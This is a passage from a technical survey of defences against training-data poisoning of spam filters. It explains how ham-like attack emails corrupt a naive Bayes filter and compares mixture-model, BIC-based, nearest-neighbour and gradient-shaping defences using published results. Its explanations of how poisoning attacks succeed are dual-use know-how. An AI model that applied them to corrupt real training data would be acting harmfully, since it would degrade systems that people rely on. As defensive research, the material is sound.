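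Suppose a share q of a class is poison, all of it at a single point at distance D from the true centre. The poison pulls the calculated centre qD towards itself, so it ends up only (1 − q)D away from that centre. If the defender discards everything beyond a fixed radius r of the calculated centre, the poison is kept as long as D is at most r/(1 − q). It can therefore be up to 2r from the true centre when q is one half, and up to 10r when q is nine tenths. The centre of the real data is qD from the calculated centre, so once q passes one half, the real data are on average further from the calculated centre than the poison is.

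The same reversal happens in the naive Bayes filter. An email's probability under the spam model is the product of its word probabilities. Under the clean spam model, the advertisement "free pills pills" is 81 times as probable as the ham-like attack email "meeting report free". At ρ = 0.5, the attack email is slightly more probable than the advertisement. At ρ = 0.9, it is 42 times as probable, so a defender who deletes the least typical spam would delete the advertisement and keep the poison.

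Smaller amounts of poison do limited damage. Steinhardt and colleagues found that both image sets were still safe with up to 5 per cent poison, even when the defender used the poisoned centres.

The nearest-neighbour defence declined similarly on email in Li and colleagues' tests. With 1,000 real ham emails hidden in the spam, the defence found 84 per cent of them. With 6,000, it found only 58 per cent and also flagged 21 per cent of the emails that were not poison. At that level, about two in five of the ham-like emails in the training data were labelled "spam", so an attack email often had other attack emails as neighbours, and their matching labels made its own look correct. A support vector machine trained on the cleaned data was 77.5 per cent accurate, compared with 75.0 per cent with no defence.

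Knowing the true centres does not fully protect a text classifier, however. Steinhardt and colleagues also attacked a classifier of film reviews that used nearly 90,000 different words as features. Even against the oracle, 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. Reviews have so many irrelevant words that an attacker can use them to do harm while staying close to the centre. Enron spam was also easier to attack than the images.

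But those attacks were carefully optimised. The oracle defence held on both images and film reviews when the researchers instead inserted copies of real examples with the opposite label, which are much closer to ham-like attack emails. A trusted standard may therefore protect better against the poison considered here than the earlier film-review result suggests.

### When most of the spam pool is poison

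Methods that clean data without a reference usually rely on most of the data being clean. For example, the guarantee for the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues covers data in which only a small fraction is corrupt. Whether that guarantee is good enough depends on the filter.

The 101 dictionary emails that broke SpamBayes made up only 2 per cent of the spam pool, and each is highly abnormal, so a method that assumes most of the pool is honest has a good chance of finding them. The multinomial filter of Miller and colleagues was not seriously damaged until about 71 per cent of the pool was poison, and the strongest attack they tried raised the share of poison to 93 per cent. The assumption of an honest majority is therefore false when that filter suffers serious damage.

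Suppose a spam pool contains 8,000 advertisements and 20,000 emails that read like office mail. The advertisements may be the real spam and the office mail sent by an attacker, or this organisation's real spam may be fraudulent office mail and the advertisements planted. Both histories produce the same pool, so no analysis of the pool can tell them apart. Most people would pick the first history, but they would be using what they know about spam from elsewhere.

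Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study a general version of this problem, in which a fraction α of the data comes from the distribution of interest and the rest can be anything. If α is one half, the fake data may have the same shape as the real data and differ only in its average, so a learner can't tell from the data which average is right.

They showed that the defender can still get a short list of answers in such cases, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. The length of the list depends on α and not on the amount of data. The method works because fake data that resemble the real data can't move the answer far, while fake data that differ a lot form a separate group, which can be given its own entry on the list. For the spam pool above, the list would contain one spam model built on advertisements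 and another built on office mail. Their results require that the real data not have too many extreme values, which may not be true of real email.

A minority group is not necessarily poison either. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that plant a pattern in training images so that it later triggers a chosen label. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats, and the trained classifier then tended to label images with hats as cats. But a data set could also contain cats in hats without an attack. In ImageNet, a standard image collection, tennis balls already work as such a trigger, although nobody planted them.

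Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence against these attacks must assume something about the clean data or about the attack. Without such an assumption, a defender cannot tell whether a cluster of invoices in a spam pool is an attacker's work or an ordinary fraud campaign.

### How many checked emails would settle it?

Outside information lets the defender choose among the candidate answers, and Charikar and colleagues showed that very little of it can be enough. In their semi-verified model, the defender has a large untrusted data set and a few examples that somebody has checked. The number of checked examples the defender needs to choose among m candidates grows only with the logarithm of m.

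With two candidate models, as in the spam pool above, one checked email can be nearly enough to tell which is right. Suppose that in the four-word filter, one candidate is the clean spam model and the other is a spam model identical to ham. A checked spam email reading "free pills pills" is about 2,800 times as probable under the clean model as under the other.

The right candidate can still be inaccurate, though. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms could produce only lists of rough answers, so the answer chosen using trusted data was rough too. How best to combine trusted and untrusted data was still an open question.

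A defender at initial training could build a small clean reference set by reading emails. If 71 per cent of the pool is poison, finding 100 real spam emails means reading about 350, which takes a day at most. But the checked emails must be a fair sample of the real spam. If the reader accepts only blatant advertisements, every fraudulent invoice will look like poison by comparison.

The reader also has to avoid mistakes, because very few are enough to make some defences fail. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector of planted image patterns that relies on 100 clean images. It caught 99.95 per cent of the poison when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11 per cent when one was poisoned, far worse than deleting images at random. A method for training on wrongly labelled images was much less sensitive to mistakes. When 20 of its 100 supposedly clean images were mislabelled, its accuracy fell from 91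 to 82 per cent, still better than the 70 per cent without any defence.

In the same study, people were good at spotting poison whose label didn't match its content, but they did about as well as chance when the attacker had made small changes to an image and left its label correct. Attack emails made of randomly drawn ham words should be among the easier ones to spot. A copied office email would take longer to judge, because the reader has to decide whether anyone could have sent it as spam for an ordinary reason.

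Checking training data identifies poisoned examples as well as clean ones, but most defences discard the poisoned ones. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both. Known poison shows where the attack is. Without it, a defence can only compare data with the clean examples and must treat anything unusual as suspect.

Their method compares each training image with the checked ones and predicts whether it is poisoned or clean according to which group it resembles more. It measures resemblance with a network trained on separate data, so it doesn't need the few checked images for training. On one standard image set, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks aimed at a single image, and discarded less than 2 per cent of the data. Having a handful of known poisons made a large difference. The spread of the clean examples across the classes mattered more than their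 number. Han and colleagues worked only with images, but a defender who has read 350 emails and found 250 of them poisoned is in a good position to try the same idea on spam.

### What still favours the defender

Miller and colleagues left the truncated attack out of this scenario because it requires knowledge of clean spam that even the filter's designer lacks. This is a weak reason. The designer lacks that knowledge because the attacker contaminated the pool, but the attacker knows which emails are poisoned. A spammer also sees a lot of spam, and public collections such as TREC 2005 contain tens of thousands of examples. If anything, ham should be harder for an outsider to know, since it is private mail. Yet Miller and colleagues did test the pure-ham attack in this scenario, and that attack draws its words from the victim's own ham model. Steinhardt and colleagues instead assume that the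 attacker knows everything, because security that depends on secrecy tends to fail.

At initial training, however, the attacker cannot experiment. Before the first filter exists, nobody can send it test messages and see which ones get through.

An archive may also contain information that the word counts omit, such as dates and sending addresses. If the defender has reason to think that the oldest emails predate any attack, they can use those as the clean set S and treat the later ones as a suspect batch, as in retraining. Sorting by sending address might expose a source whose "spam" never advertises anything. Neither method works if the attacker has been sending emails since the archive began and used many addresses.

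If the ham is clean, it is the defender's best remaining asset. Miller and colleagues assume that it is clean and use it as the reference for their own defence. The defender can then use the ham to tell which of the two histories of the spam pool is correct, if we also assume that attack emails resemble ham more closely than real spam does. Li and colleagues consider a defender who has no clean data for checking and doesn't know whether there is an attack, which emails belong to it or even which class it has corrupted. In the May 2022 revision of their paper, they described this form of the problem as largely unsolved.

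## How can a mixture model separate the attack from the real spam?

Miller and colleagues replace the filter's single spam model with two word distributions, one meant for real spam and one for the attack. They fit both to the spam pool, discard the distribution whose emails look like ham, and classify new mail with the other. The procedure is the same at retraining and at initial training, except for its starting values.

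Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) had outlined the idea a year earlier in *Adversarial Learning*. They criticised naive Bayes for using one model for a class as varied as spam, and proposed a mixture that adds a component whenever new mail fits none of the existing ones. The mixture removes that component once the attack has ended and the component's share of the mail has shrunk. The 2018 defence is simpler and uses at most two components.

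### A spam model with two components

The new spam model gives an email x the probability

P(x | s) = β₁ Πᵢ (λᵢ|1)^xᵢ + β₂ Πᵢ (λᵢ|2)^xᵢ.

Here λᵢ|1 and λᵢ|2 are the probabilities of word i in components 1 and 2, and β₁ and β₂ are the components' shares of the spam pool, which add up to one.

A mixture model differs from blending the two distributions into one because it draws all the words of an email from the same component. Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell illustrate the difference with sports news in *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*. "Ice" tends to occur with "puck", and "bat" with "base". A single word distribution for sport can't represent these pairings, but a mixture with one component for hockey and another for baseball can.

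In the four-word filter at ρ = 0.5, an equal mixture of the ham model and the clean spam model makes "free pills pills" and "meeting report meeting" each about three times as probable as the blended model does. It makes "meeting free pills" about a third as probable, but few people send such emails.

### Sorting and re-estimating

At the start, the defender doesn't know which emails belong to which component or the word probabilities for each component. The defender could find the probabilities by counting words if the emails were already assigned to components, or use Bayes' rule to assign the emails if the probabilities were known. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess at the word probabilities and then alternates between these two calculations.

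In the E-step, it computes for each email in the spam pool the probability that the email belongs to component j:

rⱼ(x) = βⱼ Πᵢ (λᵢ|j)^xᵢ / [β₁ Πᵢ (λᵢ|1)^xᵢ + β₂ Πᵢ (λᵢ|2)^xᵢ].

In the M-step, it re-estimates the shares and the word probabilities from these assignments:

βⱼ = Σₓ rⱼ(x) / (number of emails in the pool),

λᵢ|j = Σₓ xᵢ rⱼ(x) / Σₓ Nₓ rⱼ(x).

The sums run over every email in the pool, and Nₓ is the number of tokens in x. The second formula is the filter's ordinary word count, except that an email can be divided between components. An email that belongs to component 2 with probability 0.85 adds 85 per cent of its word counts to component 2 and 15 per cent to component 1. Miller and colleagues again add a millionth to every word's count to avoid zeros.

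Each round makes the pool more probable under the model, and EM stops when the improvement becomes negligible. Nigam and colleagues compare this to climbing a hill. EM reaches the top of the hill it started on, which may not be the highest. The starting values can also keep the two components from ever separating. If both began with the same word probabilities, EM would split every email in the same proportions, and the M-step would again give both components identical word probabilities.

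### Where the two scenarios differ

At retraining, the defender already has a clean filter, which gives every email in the new batch B a ham probability:

P(h | x) = α_h P(x | h) / [α_h P(x | h) + α_s P(x | s)].

Component 2 starts from the word frequencies in B, with each email weighted by this probability:

λᵢ|2 = Σₓ xᵢ P(h | x) / Σₓ Nₓ P(h | x), summed over the emails in B.

Nigam and colleagues note that naive Bayes falsely assumes words are independent, which pushes the probabilities it computes towards 0 or 1. The weights therefore nearly split the batch into two groups, and component 2 starts from the supposed spam that the old filter would have delivered.

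At initial training, the defender starts component 2 from the ham instead.

| Starting value | Retraining scenario | Initial-training scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | word frequencies in the clean spam S | word frequencies in the whole spam pool P, poison included |
| Component 2 | word frequencies in the new batch B, weighted by ham probability | word frequencies in the ham H |
| Shares β₁ and β₂ | one half each | one half each |

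Starting the "real spam" component from data that contain the attack can work, and the four-word filter shows why. In this example, ρ = 0.5 and, for simplicity, component 2 starts from the ham model in both scenarios. The table gives the probability that the E-step assigns an email to component 2. The last column assumes a very large pool of three-word emails, half drawn from the ham model and half from the clean spam model.

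| Email | Clean component 1 | Contaminated component 1, first round | Contaminated component 1, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting report meeting (attack) | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| free pills pills (real spam) | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

With the contaminated start, "meeting" has a probability of 0.25 in component 1 and 0.45 in component 2. Three such words favour component 2 by 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 5.8 to 1, which gives the probability of 0.85. The spam email is much easier to classify, because "pills" is nearly twelve times as probable in the contaminated pool as in ham. In the first round, component 1 therefore keeps nearly all of the typical real spam and loses most of the typical attack. Its probability for "meeting" falls from 0.25 to 0.119 after one round and 0.085 after two, approaching the clean value of 0.05. As component 1 gets cleaner, the next E-step separates the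 emails more sharply. With the clean start, both components are already correct in this example, and further rounds would not change them.

Real emails are longer, and each extra word adds evidence. An average attack email of 30 tokens favours component 2 by about 100,000 to 1 in the first round, even with the contaminated start. This advantage shrinks as the share of poison grows, because component 1 then also starts out resembling ham. At ρ = 0.9, the same email favours component 2 by only about 2.5 to 1, so EM needs more rounds or longer emails to separate the attack from the real spam.

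Long emails can also cause EM to assign nearly every email with near certainty in the first round, which leaves it little chance to correct a poor starting point. Nigam and colleagues describe deterministic annealing as a remedy. It raises the probabilities in the E-step to a power between zero and one and gradually increases that power. With a power of 0.1, odds of 100,000 to 1 shrink to about 3 to 1, so later rounds can still reassign the email. Miller and colleagues used ordinary EM.

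They also don't use everything the defender knows at retraining. Their E-step reassigns every email in the pool, including those in S, which the defender knows are clean. Nigam and colleagues train on both labelled and unlabelled documents, keeping the known labels fixed and letting EM assign only the rest. A defender at retraining could do the same by fixing S to component 1, so that the clean spam would belong to that component in every round, not just the first.

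### One component or two?

Two components always fit the pool at least as well as one, so a better fit does not prove that there was an attack. Miller and colleagues decide with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which charges for every extra parameter. In the form used by Li, Miller and colleagues, in *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, it is

BIC = ½ k log n − L,

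where k is the number of free parameters, n the number of emails and L the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all of them. The model with the lower value wins. One can also read BIC as the length of a message that first describes the model and then uses it to describe the data. A second component is worthwhile if it shortens the description of the emails by more than it takes to describe the component.

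In the retraining experiments, two components had the lower BIC at every attack strength except zero. Elsewhere in the paper, Miller and colleagues say more cautiously that two components had the lower BIC whenever the attack was strong enough to reduce accuracy even slightly.

A rough calculation shows why the cautious version is safer. With a dictionary of 19,080 words, a second component adds 19,079 free word probabilities (the last one follows from the others) and one share. For a pool of about 8,000 emails, each parameter adds ½ log 8,000, or about 4.5, to the penalty, so the component adds nearly 86,000. Measured as message length, that is about 15 kilobytes.

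Suppose the pool contains 8,000 real spam emails and each email has 100 tokens left after very common words are removed. Separating the attack raises L the most when the attack and the real spam have no words in common. Even then, the attack must contain about 180 emails for the rise in L to outweigh BIC's penalty for a second component. If the vocabularies overlap as much as in the four-word filter, about 550 are needed. With a smaller attack, BIC would favour a single component and the attack emails would stay in the spam model, unless the real spam itself justified a second component.

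For a filter that counts tokens, a missed attack of a few hundred ordinary emails does little general harm, since the undefended filter's accuracy fell rapidly only beyond 20,000 attack emails. A missed attack could do more harm if it concentrates on a few words, such as the names of a competitor's products. BIC sums the evidence over the whole pool, where those names are a tiny fraction of the tokens, but the damage affects the one message that contains them.

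Statisticians have long known that BIC can choose too few components when the vocabulary is large. Graham and Miller (2006) warned in *Unsupervised learning of parsimonious mixtures on large spaces* that it may grossly underestimate the number of components when there are very many features. Bhattacharya and McNicholas report in *A LASSO-penalized BIC for mixture model selection* that it often drastically underestimates the number in higher dimensions, although they add that it also tends to overestimate.

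Mixtures also violate the conditions under which BIC was derived, as Drton and Plummer (2013) point out. If one component is enough, the second can have a share of zero, and its word probabilities can then take any value without affecting the fit. In that case, the usual penalty of ½ log n for each of those probabilities has no firm justification.

A smaller penalty for adding a second component would make small attacks easier to detect. In the parsimonious mixtures that Graham and Miller developed, a component has its own probability only for the words that need one and shares the rest with other components. If 2,000 words needed separate probabilities, the penalty would fall from about 86,000 to about 9,000, plus an amount for recording which words they are. Miller and colleagues suggested parsimonious mixtures as future work and expected them to be more accurate but to require much more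 computation.

### Removing the attack component

After EM fits two components, the defender must decide which one is the attack. Miller and colleagues discard a component if a large percentage of its emails fit the ham model better than they fit the component. The remaining emails should be almost all spam.

This rule is fragile if taken literally. If EM isolates a pure-ham attack perfectly, component 2 is identical to the ham model, so its emails fit both equally well and the result depends on the priors. Under a truncated attack, component 2 fits its own emails better than the ham model does. In the four-word filter, "meeting" has a probability of 0.5 in the truncated attack and 0.45 in ham, so an attack email of 30 tokens is about 24 times as probable under component 2 as under the ham model. Miller and colleagues must have removed the right component in their experiments, because accuracy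 held up, but a defender who follows the published wording might not.

Comparing the ham model with component 1 avoids the problem. Once component 1 is clean, "meeting report meeting" is 729 times as probable under ham as under component 1, while "free pills pills" is more than 729 times as probable under component 1 as under ham.

Both versions of the test check for resemblance to ham, which can't establish that anyone intended an attack. A wave of false invoices could form its own component, fit the ham model well and be discarded. With RONI, this mistake affects one email at a time, but here the defender could lose the whole campaign at once. Reading a few emails from a component before deleting it would be an easy precaution.

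### Results

The experiments used the TREC 2005 mail and the attacks described earlier, with up to 100,000 attack emails. At retraining, the defended filter's accuracy stayed around 90 per cent at every strength of the pure-ham attack. The filter also remained accurate against the truncated attack.

The two components separated the attack emails from the real spam almost completely. The mixture classified none of the truncated attack's emails as real spam at any strength except 10,000 emails, where it misclassified one. The word probabilities of the real-spam component were essentially the same as before the attack.

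Against the pure-ham attack at initial training, the defended filter did about as well as the plain one when the attack was weak and far better when it was strong. The lack of benefit against weak attacks matters little, because the plain filter still worked against them.

At 90 per cent accuracy, the filter still misclassified about 400 of the 3,994 test emails. Other classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on clean mail from the same corpus reached 95 or 96 per cent. The 90 per cent figure covers ham and spam together, so it doesn't show how many of the 400 were ham.

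### An attack that suited the defence

The pure-ham attack is nearly ideal for this defence. At initial training, component 2 started from the same ham model that had generated the attack emails, so EM began with one of its two components already correct. An attacker who can't read the victim's mail would have to imitate ham from other sources, and component 2 would then start from a model that differs somewhat from the attack emails.

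Retraining protects the defender better against such a mismatch, because component 2 starts from the emails the attacker actually sent, provided the old filter takes them for ham. There is some evidence that this works, since the defence isolated the truncated attack even though that attack's word distribution differs from the ham model. No comparable test exists for initial training, where the defence depends more on later rounds of EM to move component 2 towards the attack.

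The words in the attack emails were also drawn independently, which is exactly what a naive Bayes component assumes. In genuine office mail, the words depend on the topic, so an email about a contract repeats different words from one about a lunch. If an attacker copied real emails, the poison would cover many topics and might not fit into one component.

Li and colleagues later tried this with real ham emails labelled as spam, using a related defence that allows many components. Most of the components EM found contained both clean and poisoned emails, so the defence usually had to remove part of a component and keep the rest. The nearly perfect separation in 2018 was therefore probably due in part to the artificial emails.

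### Spam of many kinds

Unpoisoned spam may need more than two components. Li and colleagues fitted a parsimonious mixture to the TREC 2005 corpus without any poison and obtained 18 components for the spam and 21 for the ham. Posts from a single newsgroup on Christianity needed 14. A second component in the spam pool is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) examines a Bayesian method for estimating how many components a data set has. If the assumed form of the components is even slightly wrong, the probability the method gives to any particular finite number of components falls towards zero as the data accumulate. Practitioners had already suspected that such models tend to find too many components. The paper does not analyse BIC, but naive Bayes falsely assumes that words in an email are independent, so with enough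 data BIC could favour extra components merely because they make up for that error.

The penalty for 19,080 parameters discourages adding a second component, while varied spam and a crude model of language encourage it. Which effect is stronger depends on the sizes of the dictionary and the pool, so results from one corpus may not hold for another.

If the real spam is varied, the model could use the component meant for the attack to separate kinds of real spam instead. Suppose 8,000 spam emails of 100 tokens each are split equally between pill advertisements and loan offers, and an attacker adds 1,000 ham-like emails. If the three kinds shared no words, separating the pills from the loans would raise L by about 555,000, while separating the attack from all the real spam would raise it by only about 314,000. A two-component model would therefore fit best by grouping the attack with either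 the pills or the loans. Starting component 2 from ham makes this less likely, because EM moves toward a nearby local maximum of L, but it could still happen.

Nigam and colleagues observed a related failure when separating one topic from all the others in Reuters news articles. They first used a single component for the other topics. For articles on company acquisitions, more probable models classified less accurately, with a correlation of −0.99, and accuracy dropped from 86.9 to 81.3 per cent when EM also used unlabelled articles. With about ten components for the other topics, the correlation turned positive and accuracy rose to 93.1 per cent. EM improves the model's fit, but this helps classification only if the model has enough components to describe the data.

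Miller and colleagues recognised that two components might be too few if there are several attackers, if one attack uses several kinds of email, or if real spam changes during an attack. In the last case, they would expect to recognise the attack because it lies closer to ham than the new spam does. Li, Miller and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *A Scalable Mixture Model Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*. Their version chooses the number of components based on the data, then tests which components are poisoned and which emails within those components are poisoned. They reported promising results on the TREC 2005 corpus and on Amazon product reviews.

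### The ham as clean reference

The defence relies on clean ham in both scenarios. At retraining, the ham model helps set the weights for the new batch, and at initial training it supplies the starting point for component 2. In both, it determines which component the defender discards. Miller and colleagues say that the method would work equally well with clean spam as the reference for poisoned ham, but that poison in both classes at once is harder to handle.

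Clean ham helps a defender only if the defender knows it is clean. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with an earlier BIC-based defence that treats one class as a trusted reference. To simulate a defender who doesn't know which class to trust, they used the spam to clean the ham, then the ham to clean the spam, and so on. The ham in these tests contained no poison. With 1,000 ham emails mislabelled as spam, the defence found 88 per cent of them. With 6,000, it found 11 per cent and wrongly flagged 39 per cent of the clean emails. A support vector machine trained on the remaining emails was then 57 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent with no defence.

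## What if the ham may be poisoned too?

The 2020 method of Li and colleagues failed in those last tests because the defender didn't know that the ham was clean. If the method's reference class is a spam pool full of hidden ham emails, real ham fits the "spam" well, so the method removes it. The next pass compares the spam with a ham model that has lost much of its real ham. With 3,000 ham emails hidden in the spam pool, the method still found 73 per cent of them, but with 4,000 it found only 36 per cent.

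The defender in these tests always cleaned the ham first. Cleaning the spam first would have worked better against these attacks, but it would have been the wrong order if the attacker had poisoned the ham.

Ham can be poisoned too, although the attacker considered so far could not get mail labelled ham. SpamAssassin's automatic learning, for instance, accepts emails with very low scores as ham. An organisation that builds its first filter from an archive may also treat every unreported email as ham. Li and colleagues mention two other routes, an insider and an outside firm that collects the training data.

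### Moving emails to the class that explains them best

In 2021, Li and colleagues presented a method that does not assume either the spam or the ham is clean, and in 2024 they published a fuller version in a journal. It needs only the labelled training mail, whereas the two-component defence of Miller and colleagues needed clean ham.

It relies on a ham-like attack email being more probable under a model of ham than under the spam components it has been grouped with. Moving the email to the ham class therefore improves the model's fit to the training mail. If the moves leave a spam component nearly empty, the defender can drop that component and save its parameters. Both changes lower the BIC, which the method calculates over both classes together. The procedure is as follows:

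1. Fit a mixture to each class separately with EM. Try between 1 and 25 components and keep the number with the lowest BIC. If 25 wins, raise the limit and try again.
2. Assign each email entirely to the component of its own class that gives it the highest probability.
3. For every component in both classes, calculate how much BIC would change if the defender revised it and if the defender removed it. Revising means moving out the emails that a component of the other class explains better, then re-estimating the component from the rest. Removing means deleting the component and sending each of its emails to whichever remaining component, in either class, explains it best. In both cases, the components that receive emails are re-estimated too.
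4. Carry out only the one change that lowers BIC the most.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no change lowers BIC.
6. Delete every email that has ended up in a different class from its label, and train the filter on what is left.

Suppose that, in the four-word filter, 60 per cent of the emails in a spam component are ham-like attack emails and the rest are real advertisements. The component's probability for "meeting" is then 0.29, compared with 0.45 in ham. The attack email "meeting report meeting" is 3.7 times as probable under ham as under the component, so a revision moves it to ham. The advertisement "free pills pills" stays, because it is about 260 times as probable under the component as under ham. Re-estimating the component without the attack emails makes this advertisement about eleven times as probable as before. The model then fits both kinds of email better, with no extra parameters.

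Revising a component doesn't change the number of parameters, but removing one reduces it. The method removes a component only if that reduction outweighs the poorer fit of the emails that have to move. Removal matters when nearly all of a component's emails have moved elsewhere and too few remain for reliable estimates.

The best change to one component depends on what happens to the others, and there are too many combinations to try. The method therefore takes the best single step each time, which guarantees that BIC falls but may lead to a solution that is better than its neighbours without being the best overall. Emails that the method has moved out can return in a later round, but removed components cannot. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing a component is risky if it held much genuine mail. They suggest reducing a suspect component's weight instead, but have not tested this.

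### Why the components share word probabilities

The dictionary for these tests had about 30,000 words. If every component had its own probability for each word, each component would add about 147,000 to BIC for a training set of some 17,500 emails. Li and colleagues therefore used the parsimonious mixtures described earlier, in which a component has its own probabilities only for the words that need them.

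If the components did not share probabilities, selecting the model by BIC would leave very few components, with none to group the attack emails. In the test with 3,000 mislabelled ham emails, the two mixtures had 42 components and a total BIC of about 14 million. Giving each component its own 30,000 probabilities would have made the BIC penalty alone more than 6 million.

Sharing also protects genuine mail when the method tests whether to remove a component. On clean data, the average spam component held about 490 emails. If removing it saved 147,000, the method would do so unless the log probability of its emails fell by about 300 each in their new components, which is a very large loss of fit. The method would scatter distinctive kinds of real spam among poorly matching components, and some of those emails could land in ham and be deleted. If the component had 2,000 probabilities of its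 own, the break-even loss would be only about 20 per email.

### Tests with real emails under wrong labels

Li and colleagues tested the method on the mislabelled TREC 2005 mail described earlier, with 8,651 ham and 8,835 spam emails for training and another 3,000 of each for testing. Six of their twelve attacks put ham into the spam pool only, and the other six poisoned both classes.

The classifiers they protected were again a support vector machine, logistic regression and an LSTM network, not naive Bayes. The mixtures that clean the data do use the naive Bayes assumption, since each component treats words as independent.

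This table gives the accuracy of the support vector machine. In the last column, the attacker has put 2,000 ham emails into the spam and 4,000 spam emails into the ham.

| Defence | No poison | 1,000 ham in spam | 3,000 ham in spam | 6,000 ham in spam | Both classes poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 88.7% | 82.2% | 75.0% | 71.1% |
| New method, neither class trusted | 96.8% | 96.1% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 87.3% |
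| 2020 method, clean class unknown | 95.8% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 57.0% | 71.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | 90.0% | 89.7% | 86.6% | 77.5% | 83.7% |
| Gradient shaping | 96.5% | 93.7% | 90.2% | 63.1% | 77.1% |

With 6,000 ham emails in the spam pool, the new method restored nearly all the lost accuracy. It did about as well for the other two classifiers, which reached 93.7 and 94.2 per cent accuracy. It found 89 per cent of the poison but also deleted 6.5 per cent of the clean mail, or about 1,100 emails. Poison fell from 40 per cent of the spam pool to 7 or 8 per cent, or about 680 emails.

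Poisoning both classes did more harm than putting the same number of poisoned emails in one class, and the method recovered less of the loss. In the case shown, it found 81 per cent of the poison but also deleted 11 per cent of the clean mail. Accuracy with the method was 87.3 per cent, still 16 points higher than with no defence.

The method also removes mail when there has been no attack. Li and colleagues report this inconsistently, as a rate of 1.8 per cent, which would be about 310 emails, and as a count of 789, which would be 4.5 per cent. They describe the deleted emails as ambiguous. A support vector machine trained on the remaining emails labelled only 58.6 per cent of the deleted ones correctly, little better than chance, and deleting them raised overall accuracy from 95.2 to 96.8 per cent.

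However, the stated rule for detecting an attack is much too sensitive, because it treats the training set as poisoned if even one email changes class. On the clean TREC mail, the method revised six of the 39 components and removed one, so the rule falsely detected an attack. A defender can use the method to clean an archive, but a few hundred deletions are not evidence of an attack.

As with the earlier defences, the deletions could also include spam that the filter needs to learn, such as false invoices that resemble ham.

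### When the same kind of email appears in both classes

BIC treats both labels the same way. Suppose that a ham component and a spam component both consist of ordinary office mail. The defender can remove the spam component and merge its emails into the ham, which deletes the attack emails, or remove the ham component and merge its emails into the spam, which deletes genuine office mail. If the two components have equally many parameters of their own, both choices save the same penalty, and the merged component fits the merged emails equally well.

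The tests mostly avoided this tie because the poison was mixed in with real spam. Ham emails hidden in a mixed component fit a purer ham component better than their own, while genuine ham already fits its own component. But as the attack grew, more of the poison seems to have collected in separate components. With 3,000 ham emails in the spam pool, the method removed two spam components and revised ten; with 6,000, it removed eleven and revised eleven.

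Stronger attacks could make the tie more common. When there were 6,000 mislabelled ham emails, the 8,651 genuine ones with the right label still outnumbered them. Miller and colleagues' naive Bayes filter lost accuracy rapidly only when there were more than 20,000 attack emails, against 8,000 ham emails. Li and colleagues did not test their method on spam against attacks that strong, so the results don't show whether it can rescue a naive Bayes filter from them.

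In a test on posts from five newsgroups, with a poisoning ratio of 0.5, accuracy was 42 per cent without a defence and 81 per cent with the new method. But each wrong label was chosen at random from the other four topics, so posts on any one topic carried their correct label more often than any particular wrong one. A spam filter has only two classes, so every mislabelled ham email is labelled as spam.

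### Asking the nearest neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed the nearest-neighbour defence that Li and colleagues tested. The defence gives a training example the most common label among its k nearest neighbours, but only if the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold η.

Relabelling works well against attackers who flip the most damaging labels, because those examples tend to lie deep inside the wrong class, where nearly all their neighbours have the opposite label. In a test on Spambase, flipping 20 per cent of the labels made a linear classifier's error 4.5 times as large, and relabelling brought it back close to its original level.

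That test used only 100 training examples, and the defender chose k with another 100 examples known to be clean. Paudice and colleagues consider a small trusted set reasonable because someone can check a little data before the system is deployed. But in this experiment the trusted set was as large as the training set, so the defender could have trained on the trusted set instead.

The best k also depends on the strength of the attack. On breast cancer data, larger values worked better against heavy poisoning, and smaller ones worked slightly better when there was little or none. At initial training, the defender doesn't know how heavily the data has been poisoned, if at all. Li and colleagues found that, under the strongest attack on images of handwritten digits, a support vector machine reached 95.4 per cent accuracy with k at 10 but only 84.6 per cent with k at 3.

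On the spam data, with k set to 10, the nearest-neighbour method did relatively well when both classes contained poison. Splitting the poison between the classes leaves each mislabelled email with fewer mislabelled neighbours. With 4,000 ham emails labelled as spam and 2,000 spam emails labelled as ham, it found slightly more of the poison than the new method (84 against 81 per cent), but it also deleted or relabelled more clean mail (about 13 against 8 per cent).

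In a spam filter, relabelling has the further drawback that it can let an attacker influence the ham model. An attacker whose mail always enters the training data as spam normally cannot do this, but if the defender relabels a ham-like attack email as ham, the attacker's words go into that model. Deleting the email avoids this.

### Limiting or removing the strongest pulls

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples have much larger gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients point in different directions. An example's gradient determines how it changes the classifier's parameters during training. Their defence, gradient shaping, keeps every example but limits its influence. They tried it with an algorithm designed for privacy, which shortens any gradient above a set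 length and then adds random noise.

On the TREC mail, gradient shaping beat nearest-neighbour relabelling for the support vector machine as long as the spam pool contained no more than 3,000 ham emails. With 5,000 or more, gradient shaping did worse than no defence. It limits how much each example can affect training, which works best when a few examples each have a large effect. Thousands of mislabelled emails can change the classifier a lot even if each has a small effect.

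Li and colleagues used the maximum length and noise level that the inventors had recommended for logistic regression. When they used the same settings with the LSTM network, its accuracy on clean mail fell from 96.3 to 83.4 per cent. They suspect the settings caused the drop, but a defender without clean mail could not have found better ones or even noticed the drop.

A naive Bayes filter learns by counting words, so it has no gradients to shorten. The closest equivalent to shortening them is Mason's suggested limit on tokens per email, which would hardly affect a pure-ham attack.

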